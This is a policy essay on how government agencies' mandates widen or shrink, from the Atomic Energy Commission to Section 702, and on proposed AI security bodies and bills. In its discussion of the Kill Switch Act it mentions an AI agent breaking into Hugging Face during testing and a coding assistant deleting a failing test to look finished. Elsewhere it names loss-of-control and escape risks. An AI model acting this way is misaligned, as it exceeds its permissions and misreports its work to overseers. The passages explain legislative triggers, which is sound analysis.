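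An agency's survival can also hide a change in its mission. The Tennessee Valley Authority began in 1933 with work on flood control, soil erosion and hydroelectric dams, and fifty years later it was a large operator of nuclear power stations. Most studies count it as one long-lived agency.

At least one study measures changes of purpose directly. Boin, Kofman and colleagues (2016), in *Does organizational adaptation really matter?*, used the *United States Government Manual*, an official handbook in which each agency describes itself every year. They compared each year's statement of purpose with the previous one for 142 independent agencies from 1933 to 2011, and counted the purposes added or dropped.

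Forty-two of the agencies never changed their stated mission, while 13 changed it at least twenty times. The average agency added 0.115 purposes a year and dropped 0.094, a net gain of one purpose roughly every 48 years. Agencies dropped purposes almost as often as they added them, which is good evidence that mandates do not always widen.

The count by Boin and his co-authors is weaker evidence about security agencies. It relies on statements the agencies supplied themselves, and a secret programme such as Operation CHAOS would never have appeared in one. It also gives a small new purpose the same weight as a huge one, and does not measure changes in powers, coverage or the use of records. Boin and his co-authors left out bureaus inside cabinet departments, such as the FBI, FinCEN and the Bureau of Industry and Security.

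They also found that an agency that had rewritten its mission a year before Congress legislated on it was about seven times as likely to end as one that had not. Agencies that changed their mission after the legislation did better. Perhaps Congress punishes agencies that act on their own, or perhaps an agency already in trouble may both rewrite its mission and attract new laws. The data contain only about fifty of these early changes.

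### An office that closed and a committee that returned

The US Office of Censorship is among the clearest examples of a powerful agency that closed on time. Roosevelt created it in December 1941, days after Pearl Harbor. It opened letters and read cables that crossed the border, and at its peak it employed more than 14,000 people. It gave newspapers and radio stations only a voluntary code, which asked them not to publish military facts such as troop movements but left them free to criticise the government.

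Byron Price, the director of the US Office of Censorship, was an Associated Press editor who thought that only people who disliked censorship should be trusted to practise it. He ended the press code as soon as Japan surrendered in August 1945, and the office closed in November. This was easy because the legal power to censor mail was tied to the war, everyone could see that the war was over, and newspapers wanted the office gone. Price also had a career to go back to, so he had little to gain from keeping the office open.

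Yet the government continued one of its functions, collecting copies of international telegrams through Project SHAMROCK until 1975. Anyone judging by the list of agencies in 1946 would have thought the collection had ended.

CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, lost its purpose more gradually. The United States and its allies set it up in 1949 to keep military and industrial technology from the Soviet bloc. Members agreed on common lists, and any of them could veto another's request to sell a listed item. As the Cold War ended, they cut the industrial list heavily and then dissolved the committee on 31 March 1994.

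Most members went on controlling the same goods under their own laws while they negotiated a replacement. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which began work in 1996, has a wider membership than CoCom had, including Russia, and covers conventional weapons as well as dual-use goods. But no member can veto another's exports, so it has much less power than CoCom did. Governments had closed CoCom because its enemy no longer existed, and they were unwilling to give a general-purpose successor the same veto.

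### The Atomic Energy Commission

The US Atomic Energy Commission is the closest precedent for a public monopoly over a dangerous technology. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, it owned all the country's fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, and nearly all the plants that could make it. It also controlled "restricted data", defined as all information about atomic weapons, the production of fissile material or its use for power, unless the commission released it. On its face, this definition covered a design that a physicist worked out alone at home. In 1950 the commission made *Scientific American* destroy 3,000 copies of an issue because of physicist Hans Bethe's article on the hydrogen bomb, although he had drawn on published facts.

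The mandate changed repeatedly over the next quarter of a century:

| Year | Change | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | Private firms may own reactors under licence; the commission must encourage civil nuclear power | Congress |
| 1957 | Project Plowshare, to find civil uses for nuclear explosions | The commission, with money from Congress |
| 1964 | Private firms may own fissile material | Congress |
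| 1971 | Reactor licensing must take full account of environmental effects | A federal appeals court, applying a new law |
| 1971 | Research on better ways to meet the country's energy needs in general | Congress |
| 1974 | Abolition; one successor regulates, another does research and makes weapons | Congress |

The commission took on new purposes, most of them authorised, while its monopoly shrank. Congress broke the monopoly in 1954 after an open and bitter debate about private power companies. By then the Soviet Union and Britain both had the bomb, so secrecy protected less than it had in 1946, and American firms wanted to build reactors.

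Plowshare is the most doubtful case. The commission set off 27 test explosions for it between 1961 and 1973, and its scientists proposed digging a harbour in Alaska with hydrogen bombs. Congress knew about the programme and funded it, but the idea came from the commission's own weapons laboratory, which had an interest in finding peaceful uses for bombs.

The same commission could also read its mandate very narrowly. In the late 1960s New Hampshire wanted it to consider the damage that hot water from a planned reactor would do to a river. The commission replied that it had authority only over radiation, and a federal appeals court agreed in 1969. Congress then passed a general environmental law, and in *Calvert Cliffs* (1971) another appeals court ruled that the commission had to apply it properly and accused it of making a mockery of the Act. Wilson's account of refused tasks fits this well,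 because considering the damage from hot water would have slowed the reactors the commission was supposed to promote, while Plowshare gave its laboratories something new to do.

Many critics thought that an agency could not both promote reactors and judge whether they were safe. The 1974 law separated these jobs, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing in January 1975. The research side became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. The department inherited work on how radiation damages genes, which led it to start what became the Human Genome Project in 1986. Few people in 1946 would have expected this from the successor to a bomb-making agency, but each step followed sensibly from the one before.

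### Two inspectorates

International bodies have a mixed record of keeping their mandates narrow, although their dependence on members' consent might be expected to make widening harder. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants and investigates alleged attacks under a treaty that took effect in 1997. For years its investigators in Syria could say whether someone had used a chemical weapon, but not who. A separate team, which the UN Security Council had set up in 2015, named those responsible until Russia vetoed an extension of the team's mandate in November 2017.

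Britain then called a special conference of the treaty's members. In June 2018 they voted by 82 to 24 to let the organisation's staff identify the perpetrators of attacks in Syria. When members cannot agree by consensus, the treaty requires two-thirds of the votes cast for such decisions, and this one received 77%. Russia objected that only an amendment could grant this power. A single state can block an amendment by voting against it, so Russia could have stopped the change under that procedure. The majority relied on an article that lets the conference take measures to ensure compliance with the treaty.

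The treaty's members authorised this expansion by vote after a public debate, and it was close to the organisation's original purpose. But 24 governments found that a treaty they had joined partly because of its strict amendment rule could change without an amendment. States that worry about such surprises may be slower to join the next treaty.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was more cautious. In 1991 the world learned that Iraq had hidden a nuclear weapons programme from the agency's inspectors, and the agency's staff drew up reforms in response. Some, such as taking environmental samples at places inspectors could already visit, fitted within existing agreements, so the agency introduced them directly. The rest needed new legal authority, so in 1997 the governing board approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access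 to more places.

The Additional Protocol binds only the states that accept it. More than 140 have done so, while Brazil and Egypt long declined. Iran applied it voluntarily for a time and then stopped. The agency therefore gains these powers only with a state's permission, but its inspectors lack them in some of the places where people most want them.

### Closed lists and expiry dates

Buyers can get around export controls by staying just outside a published list. The chemical weapons treaty handles this problem better by banning any toxic chemical that someone intends as a weapon, listed or not. It uses its three lists of chemicals mainly to decide which plants face the heaviest reporting and inspection. Firms that make harmless products can still find out in advance what they have to report. When Russian agents attacked the former spy Sergei Skripal in England in March 2018, their poison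 belonged to a chemical family that wasn't on the lists. The treaty already prohibited its use, and members added the family in 2019.

A sunset clause ends a power on a set date unless its supporters win a majority to keep it, whereas normally its opponents would need a majority to end it. In the study of 142 independent agencies, those with a sunset clause were more than twice as likely to end. Even so, the 11 New Deal bodies that had one lasted an average of 21.6 years, against 29.8 for the others, according to Boin and colleagues. Legislators rarely set a deadline twenty years away, so many of the 11 probably outlived their first one. The Financial Action Task Force likewise renewed its fixed terms until its members dropped the time limit.

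Section 215, the basis for the bulk collection of telephone records, lapsed on 15 March 2020 after the House and the Senate failed to agree on a renewal, and Congress did not revive it in the years that followed. The government was left with an older and much narrower power to obtain records from businesses such as hotels and car-rental firms. But the expiry clause exempted investigations that had already begun, and officials could still get records in other ways, including by subpoena or by buying them. In January 2024 Senator Ron Wyden published a letter in which the NSA confirmed that it bought some of Americans' internet records from commercial brokers without a warrant.

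The NSA had also stopped using the replacement telephone programme a year before the lapse, because it produced too many errors for too little benefit. That made it easier to let the power expire.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is a harder test, because the agencies value it highly. Since 2008 it has let them require American communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad, including those exchanged with Americans. The government estimates that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it, according to *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026).

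Congress met every deadline for renewal until 2026, but not always with much deliberation. In December 2023 it put a short extension into an $886 billion defence bill, as Reason's *Congress Renews Warrantless Digital Spying Program* (2023) describes. The Speaker had promised separate votes on two competing bills, one to reform the programme and one to expand it, but did not hold them. A Senate motion to strip the extension from the defence bill failed with 34 votes in favour. In April 2024 Congress renewed the section for two years, with tighter rules for FBI searches but also a broader definition of the companies that have to help. Deadlines therefore give an agency's supporters a chance to seek wider powers for it, as well as giving its critics a chance to cut them.

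Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026. The House had voted 235 to 191 in April to extend it to 2029, but the Senate declined by 47 to 52 to take up the extension, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. On 11 June the House rejected a short extension by 198 to 218. Democrats had refused to support an extension while Bill Pulte, a housing regulator, was acting director of national intelligence, so the lapse was partly the result of a dispute about one appointment.

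The lapse changed little at first. Each year a special court approves "certifications" that set the scope of collection, and the law allows collection to continue until they expire. The current ones expire on 17 March 2027. A lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union explains in Shutt's *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves* that Congress included this provision in case the law lapsed. Senator Chuck Grassley warned that companies might challenge the arrangement in court and that collection could stop for a while. In November the new intelligence director, Jay Clayton, told senators that there had been no substantial decline.

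The same deadline ended the government's special powers to target Americans abroad but left the rest of the Act in force, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *FISA Section 702 Lapsed on Friday* (2026). Officials could still ask the court for an order against a particular suspect.

The sunset did give reformers some leverage, though. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, warned that Congress would pass "a very different 702" if the matter waited until 2027. Some senators wanted to attach a renewal to a larger bill again, which would avoid a separate vote on whether the FBI needs a warrant to search for Americans' messages. As of 18 November, it was unsettled whether the defence bill would include the renewal, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). A sunset clause works best if the power stops on the expiry date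 and legislators must vote on renewal separately, and Section 702 had neither protection.

### Limits on the use of data

Congress justified Section 702 as a tool for foreign intelligence, but the FBI can search the data collected under it. In 2021 the FBI ran more than 3.3 million searches for information on Americans, over half of them in a single inquiry into foreign hacking. That year the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court documented 40 cases in which agents had used the data to investigate purely domestic crimes, including health-care fraud. After the FBI tightened its rules, the reported number of searches for information on Americans fell to about 5,500 in 2024.

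That official count may be too low, because it would miss any searches that nobody logged. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* reports that in March 2026 the court objected to search filters that let analysts reach Americans' messages without the approvals, written reasons and records that the 2024 law requires. A purpose limit on data depends heavily on such details, because software designers can design a search so that it doesn't legally look like one.

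The US census has a stronger limit and a better record. Federal law bars the Census Bureau from giving anyone's answers to other agencies, including the police, and staff who do so can go to prison. In 1980 four FBI agents came to a census office in Colorado Springs with a search warrant. A census worker held them off until her superiors had settled the matter, and the agents saw no confidential answers.

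But the limit had failed when the pressure was greatest. In 1942 Congress suspended census confidentiality for the war, and the next year the bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. Congress restored the protection in 1947. The restriction survived ordinary requests because breaking it was a crime and the bureau needed people to trust it with their answers, but neither reason stopped a frightened Congress from suspending it.

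### Separate agencies

Dividing work between agencies removes some of the motives for expansion. After 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had no reactors to promote, so it had less reason to approve a doubtful one. Congress softened this separation openly, by statute, in 2024. It told the commission to rewrite its mission statement so that its licensing would not unnecessarily limit the civil use of nuclear energy. Supporters of nuclear power thought that a regulator responsible only for safety had become too slow, which is what the theory of blame asymmetry would predict.

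Separation does much less to contain information. Through its watch lists, the NSA gave drug investigators and the FBI intelligence from interceptions they had no power to make themselves. A rule that formally separates two agencies needs a second rule about what information they can share.

### Amendment rules and courts

Strict amendment rules block good changes as readily as bad ones. In 1999 the members of the IAEA agreed to enlarge its governing board and give several regions more seats. The change needs formal acceptance by two-thirds of the members, and 25 years later it still had not taken effect. When members want a change badly enough, they look for an easier procedure, as the chemical weapons conference did in 2018. A strict amendment rule therefore does little to prevent a change if the charter permits an easier way to make it.

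Courts can close such alternatives if somebody brings a case. In 1996 the FDA announced that nicotine was a drug and that it could regulate cigarettes. Tobacco companies sued, and in 2000 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that Congress had never given the agency this authority, which Congress then did in 2009. Judicial review had turned what might have been mission creep into an authorised expansion, as a defender of narrow mandates would hope. But it also delayed by thirteen years the regulation of a product that was killing about 400,000 Americans a year.

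People under secret surveillance are in a weaker position than the tobacco companies, which knew about the rule and could afford lawyers. When lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged Section 702, the Supreme Court dismissed their case in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) because they could not prove that anyone had intercepted their messages. Only the surveillance court regularly reviews the programme, and it is reluctant to shut the programme down. In March 2026 it authorised another year of collection despite the faults it had found. The administration missed the 13 September legal deadline for publishing the ruling and had not published it by late October. Two senators accused the administration of hiding the contents while Congress debated the renewal.

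### When a narrow mandate misses the danger

Iraq shows the danger of a narrow mandate. In the 1980s IAEA inspectors regularly checked Iraq's declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha, the country's main nuclear research centre. In other buildings on the same site, Iraqi scientists were working on ways to enrich uranium for a bomb. The inspectors did not look in those buildings because their job was to verify declared material. Custom had made the mandate narrower than its text, since the agency could demand a special inspection but had never used this power to search for undeclared work.

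Officials who expect to be punished for breaking a rule tend to avoid even some of what it allows. This also happened in the United States before the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Justice Department had restricted what intelligence officers could share with criminal investigators, to stop prosecutors from using intelligence wiretaps to get round the rules on criminal evidence. In August 2001 the FBI began to look for Khalid al-Mihdhar, who soon afterwards helped to hijack one of the planes. A criminal investigator in New York wanted to join the search, but colleagues told him that the rules forbade it. The 9/11 Commission concluded that they had misread the rules.

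American drug law allows temporary additions to a closed list to limit this drawback. Dealers can escape a ban on a named drug by selling a slightly different molecule. Since 1984 the attorney general has been able to quickly ban a new substance that poses an imminent hazard, but only for a limited time, now at most three years. In February 2018 the Drug Enforcement Administration used this power to ban all unlisted chemical relatives of fentanyl at once.

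Officials acted without waiting for Congress, as the order's designers intended, but the order was very broad. It covered substances that nobody had tested, some of which may be harmless or medically useful, and researchers complained that it made the substances hard to study. Congress extended the ban repeatedly, often inside larger spending bills, and made it permanent in July 2025 with easier rules for research.

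## How widely current AI security mandates are drawn

No AI custodian exists, and none of the main AI bills before the US Congress would create one. Britain and the United States have so far produced two testing institutes, an executive order, a task force and some draft laws. Each must define which AI it covers, and politicians have already rewritten much of that wording. AI is harder to define in law than fentanyl-related substances, because chemists can agree on which molecules are related to fentanyl.

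### Two institutes and their new names

Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The institutes tested new models for dangerous capabilities with the developers' agreement, but could not stop a release. Both were set up without legislation, so later governments could change their remits by announcement.

The British institute began with a wide remit that included weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and harms to society such as biased decisions. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute, and his department announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. At the same time the institute gained a team, run jointly with the Home Office, to study criminal uses of AI such as fraud and child abuse images. Its remit therefore excluded some subjects that call for political judgements,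 but now included ordinary crimes far short of catastrophe. Kyle said the institute's work would not change, and he was at least partly right, since its researchers continued to study how well chatbots can shift people's political opinions.

The American institute was set up after President Biden signed an executive order in October 2023. The order covered subjects from biological weapons to civil rights and jobs, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, the order's entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, tags it with 22 strategies for governing AI.

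In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. He gave the centre a seemingly narrower focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. He also told it to look for backdoors in foreign AI systems and to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, a task closer to trade diplomacy.

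A month later Trump's AI Action Plan asked the centre to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points, and in September 2025 the centre published scores for this in a report on the Chinese company DeepSeek. The American centre had moved closer to judging political speech, which its British counterpart had just moved away from. But it could only publish its findings, not restrict a model.

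In June 2026 the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill that would write the centre into law under a third name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress had given the centre up to $10 million for the year, and the bill would authorise $20 million a year until 2032. The public push for a bigger budget came from the bill's sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, who thought $20 million too little for a body with so many responsibilities. He proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew what the work would cost.

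### The executive order of June 2026

Trump's officials spent months dismissing the idea that AI posed national security risks. Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, says this changed in April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and people saw how good it was at cyberattacks. Some officials began to talk of an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

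The order that Trump signed on 2 June was much milder. Its text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary process:

1. The NSA, the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop classified tests of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities".
2. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
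3. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The benchmark covers only cyberattacks, so a model that was very good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would fall outside it. A May draft allowed a review of up to 90 days, and some in the industry had lobbied for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. The signed version shortened the review period and added the commerce secretary to the officials whom the agencies must consult. Without that late addition, the Commerce Department, which runs the government's civilian testing centre, would have had no named role in the process.

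The order denies that "this section" authorises any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit for AI models. This limits what officials can claim under the order, but it does not affect the powers they have from elsewhere, all of which another clause preserves. Ten days later, Lutnick used export law to restrict Mythos and its sister model Fable without contradicting the order.

Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that the order builds "significant institutional architecture" although it is formally voluntary. The order has no sunset clause, so the tests, staff and a working definition would already be in place if a future Congress wanted to make reviews compulsory. The benchmark is classified, so outsiders may not be able to tell if the NSA lowers the threshold. According to Lau and colleagues, Dean Ball, the main author of Trump's AI Action Plan, complained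 in June that the requirements for a developer to get approval kept changing and were "always a secret, even to the administration itself". Ball was about to join OpenAI, which had an interest in the matter, but he also knew the administration well.

The order is vague about what the NSA may do with what it learns. It calls for rules on confidentiality and use but leaves the agencies and developers to decide their content. These rules matter because the NSA both examines frontier models and uses them. It reportedly keeps access to Mythos under a waiver, and a model that finds software flaws is useful to an agency that breaks into foreign computers.

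Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, a regulated company, responded to the order by calling for stronger powers and wider purposes than the president wanted. He proposed compulsory third-party testing and said governments should be able to block risky releases on four grounds: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and autonomous self-improvement.

### Compulsory review by the NSA

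Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. According to the government technology news site MeriTalk, the bill would make NSA review compulsory and extend it to chemical, biological and radiological weapons. Before first releasing a model or a substantially modified version of it, developers would have to submit it with information about its training, safety tests and planned release. The NSA would have 30 days to examine it and could take 30 more.

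Companies would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, which would give an agency that Truman created to intercept communications something close to a veto over American commercial products. If Congress passed the bill after open debate, this would be an authorised expansion. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances needed. He is probably right about the clearances for tests that use secret knowledge of weapons.

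Unusually, the bill lets developers release a model if the government misses its deadline. The NSA therefore could not avoid blame by never deciding, but it could still send a long list of demands on day 59, and blame asymmetry gives it a reason to do so.

### A shutdown power with movable limits

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the secretary of homeland security, acting through CISA, order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system after a "covered incident". Companies would have to build the means to do this in advance. The act would initially cover a system only if the computing power used to develop it cost more than $100 million at market prices and the company earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year.

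These figures can change, because the secretary must update both definitions by rule within 90 days and then every year. The bill lists factors to consider, including the burden on small businesses and capabilities that matter for national security, and ends with "such other factors as the Secretary determines relevant", a residual clause that bears on whom the agency may control. The rules would be public, but Congress would not have to vote on them.

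Some of the incidents that trigger the power are grave, such as unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. Another trigger, a "loss-of-control scenario", has no minimum harm. In this scenario, the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. An AI coding assistant that deletes a failing test to make its program look finished is arguably doing that. The secretary's orders must be proportionate, so a deleted test could not justify shutting down a whole service, but the company would have to report it within 15 days.

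The companies' new switch must also be able to cut off individual users whom the company or the secretary identifies as likely to break the law or the company's terms of service. The secretary could order this only after a covered incident. Still, a tool that can remove any user for any offence has many uses beyond stopping runaway AI, and police forces would recognise them.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime, and the request would count as refused if the secretary didn't reply within five days. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. The secretary would have to report every order to Congress, which makes secret use harder. The information companies submit would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and the bill doesn't limit which other agencies may use it. The bill also has no sunset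 clause.

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) says this breach prompted the bill but notes that it might not have been covered. The breach began during an internal test of an unreleased model, and the bill excludes incidents in structured testing and applies to systems that companies offer to others.

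Timing helps to explain the mismatch. The copy of the bill on Lieu's website has a drafting date of 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, so the breach gave a boost to an existing text. The bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu, whom House Democrats have since elected to their fourth-highest post, wants it passed before this Congress ends on 3 January.

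### A threshold that officials can only raise

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Obernolte wrote with the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, has the tightest definition of danger. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come about in one of these ways:

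- the model gives help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available;
- it carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- it escapes the control of its developer or user.

The bill excludes lawful federal government activity and information that people can already find elsewhere. Biased decisions and political disinformation don't fit any of the categories.

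The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A Commerce Department official may raise this threshold by regulation but may not lower it, so only Congress could extend the law to smaller models. In MIRI's draft agreement, by contrast, the agency's head could lower a threshold immediately.

The price of this protection is that the law may gradually miss its target. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, as in the estimate that MIRI's authors cite, then a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need

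10²⁶ ÷ 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁴

in three years, far below the threshold. The bill tells the official to take such advances into account, but the only thing she could do about them is leave the threshold where it is.

The powers are broader than the definition of danger might suggest. Large developers would have to publish safety plans and file a disclosure statement before developing or running frontier models. The very largest would have to hire department-licensed auditors, who would report at least every six months. The auditors would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which means assessing its usefulness as well as its danger.

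Under the bill, the commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would need a written finding with facts and reasons, and every order would have to state the conditions for lifting it. Lutnick gave no reasons in his letter to Anthropic. The bill would give his office more power than export law does, because it covers domestic development, but it would also require him to explain how he used that power.

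Only officials with a "specific need to know" could see companies' confidential reports on incidents and risks. That is a better safeguard than the Kill Switch Act offers, but weaker than a list of permitted purposes, because assigning an official a new task also gives them a new need to know. State attorneys general could also ask to receive the reports.

The scope of this bill has already both narrowed and widened. It began as one part of a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, Trahan began to rework it. Lau and colleagues, citing a Politico report, write that her version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

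That would include the danger MacAskill listed first, which could matter long before anyone dies. The original bill would have barred states from adding their own obligations in the areas it covers, while the new one would override only weaker state laws. Trahan published an outline on 19 November, but a week later the text was still unpublished and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

### The Super Intelligence Force

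On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on social media. Its task is to coordinate the government's work on AI so that the country "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", as quoted in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton, the national intelligence director, leads the group, which reports to Trump and his chief of staff. The other members head the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology office and the government's personnel office.

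Trump gave no details of the Force's powers or of any oversight, as The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted the next day. Eastern Eye describes it as a coordinating body rather than a conventional regulator. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the government's role should be. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due at the beginning of February 2027. The Force's first job is therefore to advise on a government role that it might itself take on.

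The task force's charter lists civil liberties, cybersecurity, standards for models and overregulation among its topics, and allows an extension. *The Task Force Is Real* (The White Rabbit Report, 2026), a newsletter, gives these details second-hand from a copy Politico obtained. It also traces the name to Trump's order in September that agencies write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Until officials agree on a new definition, the term means whatever federal law already calls AI. That definition is broad enough to include a bank's fraud detector, although the name suggests a concern with superhuman machines.

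The Justice Department set up its own task force nine days after the Force was created. It targets misuse of AI by foreign states, criminal organisations, and people or companies engaged in "fraud or other unlawful conduct", according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). It also takes over the work of an earlier group that the department set up to challenge state AI laws. If the task force asks, prosecutors should tell it before they open a case involving AI.

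In November a viral post claimed that the two bodies were using AI to examine the midterm elections. The newsletter checked the department's memorandum and found no mention of such work. Publishing a mandate, even a loosely worded one, lets people check claims like this against it.

### The mandates side by side

The table describes the bills as their sponsors introduced them.

| Body or text | Purposes | Coverage | Powers | Uses of what it collects | Clauses that widen or limit it |
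|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Research on serious AI risks, including crime | Models that developers share | None over releases | Set by agreement with developers | Exclusion: no focus on bias or free speech. Amendment: ministers can change the remit |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Security testing, standards, resisting foreign regulation | Models that developers share, and foreign models | None over releases | Set by agreement; it publishes some results | Amendment: the commerce secretary can change the remit until Congress legislates |
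| June 2026 order | Cybersecurity | Models above a classified threshold | Voluntary access for up to 30 days | Left to rules made under the order | Exclusion: no licensing under its review section. Amendment: the president. No sunset |
| American AI Security Act | Cyber, chemical, biological and radiological threats | New or substantially modified covered models | Compulsory NSA review, 30 days plus 30 | Review before release | Limit: release allowed if the government misses its deadline |
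| AI Kill Switch Act | Loss of control and serious accidents | $100 million computing cost and $500 million revenue | Shutdown orders, subpoenas, fines | Exempt from public disclosure; no limit on sharing within government | Residual clause and yearly amendment of coverage by the secretary. Exclusions: testing, non-commercial use. No sunset |
| FRONTIER Act | Listed catastrophic risks | Above 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties by revenue and spending | Audits, emergency orders, fines | Officials with a need to know; state attorneys general on request | Amendment: officials may only raise thresholds. Exclusions: public information, lawful federal activity |
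| Super Intelligence Force | American leadership in AI, and protecting Americans' interests | All AI | Coordination; others unstated | Unstated | Amendment: the president. Report due in 120 days, extendable |

### What has moved the boundaries

The record covers only three years and mostly concerns bodies that cannot compel anyone, so it will not show whether AI mandates creep. The FBI's first investigations of political opinion took decades to come to light, and a classified benchmark could hide a similar change. The visible record shows mandates shrinking as well as growing. Trump scrapped Biden's broad order and sixteen months later signed a narrower one about cyberattacks, while British ministers removed bias from their AI institute's remit and added fraud.

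Elections and frightening events explain most of these changes better than agencies' ambitions do. The June order is probably limited to cyberattacks because Mythos was good at them, and a scare about an engineered virus would have led to a different text. Presidents, ministers and legislators made nearly all the public proposals, although an agency that wanted a wider role could have lobbied for it in private.

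The clearest recent dispute over jurisdiction is in Congress. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House in January, has not ruled out a special committee on AI. Some of the Democrats about to take over existing committees are reportedly lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions.

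## Would an AI custodian's mandate widen?

None of the AI bodies that exist so far has exclusive control over anything, so nobody can look up what became of an AI custodian's mandate. People who expect it to widen have to rely on an argument, which has four premises:

1. Even if engineers can separate dangerous capabilities from harmless ones, somebody still has to judge which capabilities are dangerous.
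2. People will blame the custodian more for a danger it missed than for a harmless model it stopped.
3. The custodian's access to models, its experts and its power to shut systems down would be useful for many purposes besides its own.
4. Those who could refuse to widen the mandate will lack either the information or the motive to do so.

The conclusion is that the mandate will widen. This version of the argument is a reconstruction, but critics of AI regulation have made most of its points separately. Dean Ball, later the main author of Trump's AI Action Plan, came closest to making the whole argument in *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, published in Hyperdimensional in 2024. He was writing about SB 1047, a California bill that would have created a Frontier Model Division to guard against catastrophes caused by the largest models.

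Ball asked what the division's staff would do if no catastrophe came. He thought they would still want to prove their worth and would look for something to police. In his example, parents start teaching their children at home with AI, which threatens teachers' jobs in a state with a powerful teachers' union. The union's allies in the legislature turn to the division because it understands the models. The division has no authority over schooling, but it can find fault with a developer's safety paperwork, demand internal records or sue. The legislators then reward it with more staff and wider powers.

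California never tested this prediction, because the bill's sponsor removed the division in August 2024 and the governor vetoed the rest the next month. One of Ball's readers also reasonably objected that if a scandal broke and no such agency existed, politicians would write a new law in a panic, and it might well be broader than anything a small existing agency would have done. So government control over AI might widen more without a custodian, even if a custodian's mandate did widen.

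### Who decides what is dangerous

Suppose a test shows that a model raises the share of novices who can complete a hazardous laboratory procedure from 5% to 8%. Even if the test is perfectly accurate, somebody has to decide whether a rise of three percentage points is too much and what to compare the model with, since 7% of novices might have succeeded with last year's free model.

Supporters of regulation see the problem too. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early case for regulating the most capable models, warns that a regulator that decides which capabilities count as dangerous may broaden the definition over time, which it calls "regulatory creep". It suggests that legislatures could prevent this by specifying the factors a regulator should consider. Ho and colleagues likewise name "maintaining appropriate scope" as a key challenge for an international standards body.

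MacAskill's comparison with fraud is the best objection to this premise, because courts apply imprecise laws every day. In his note for Forethought, he adds that the custodian could place supervisors inside the companies it oversees and that those companies would have little reason to cheat.

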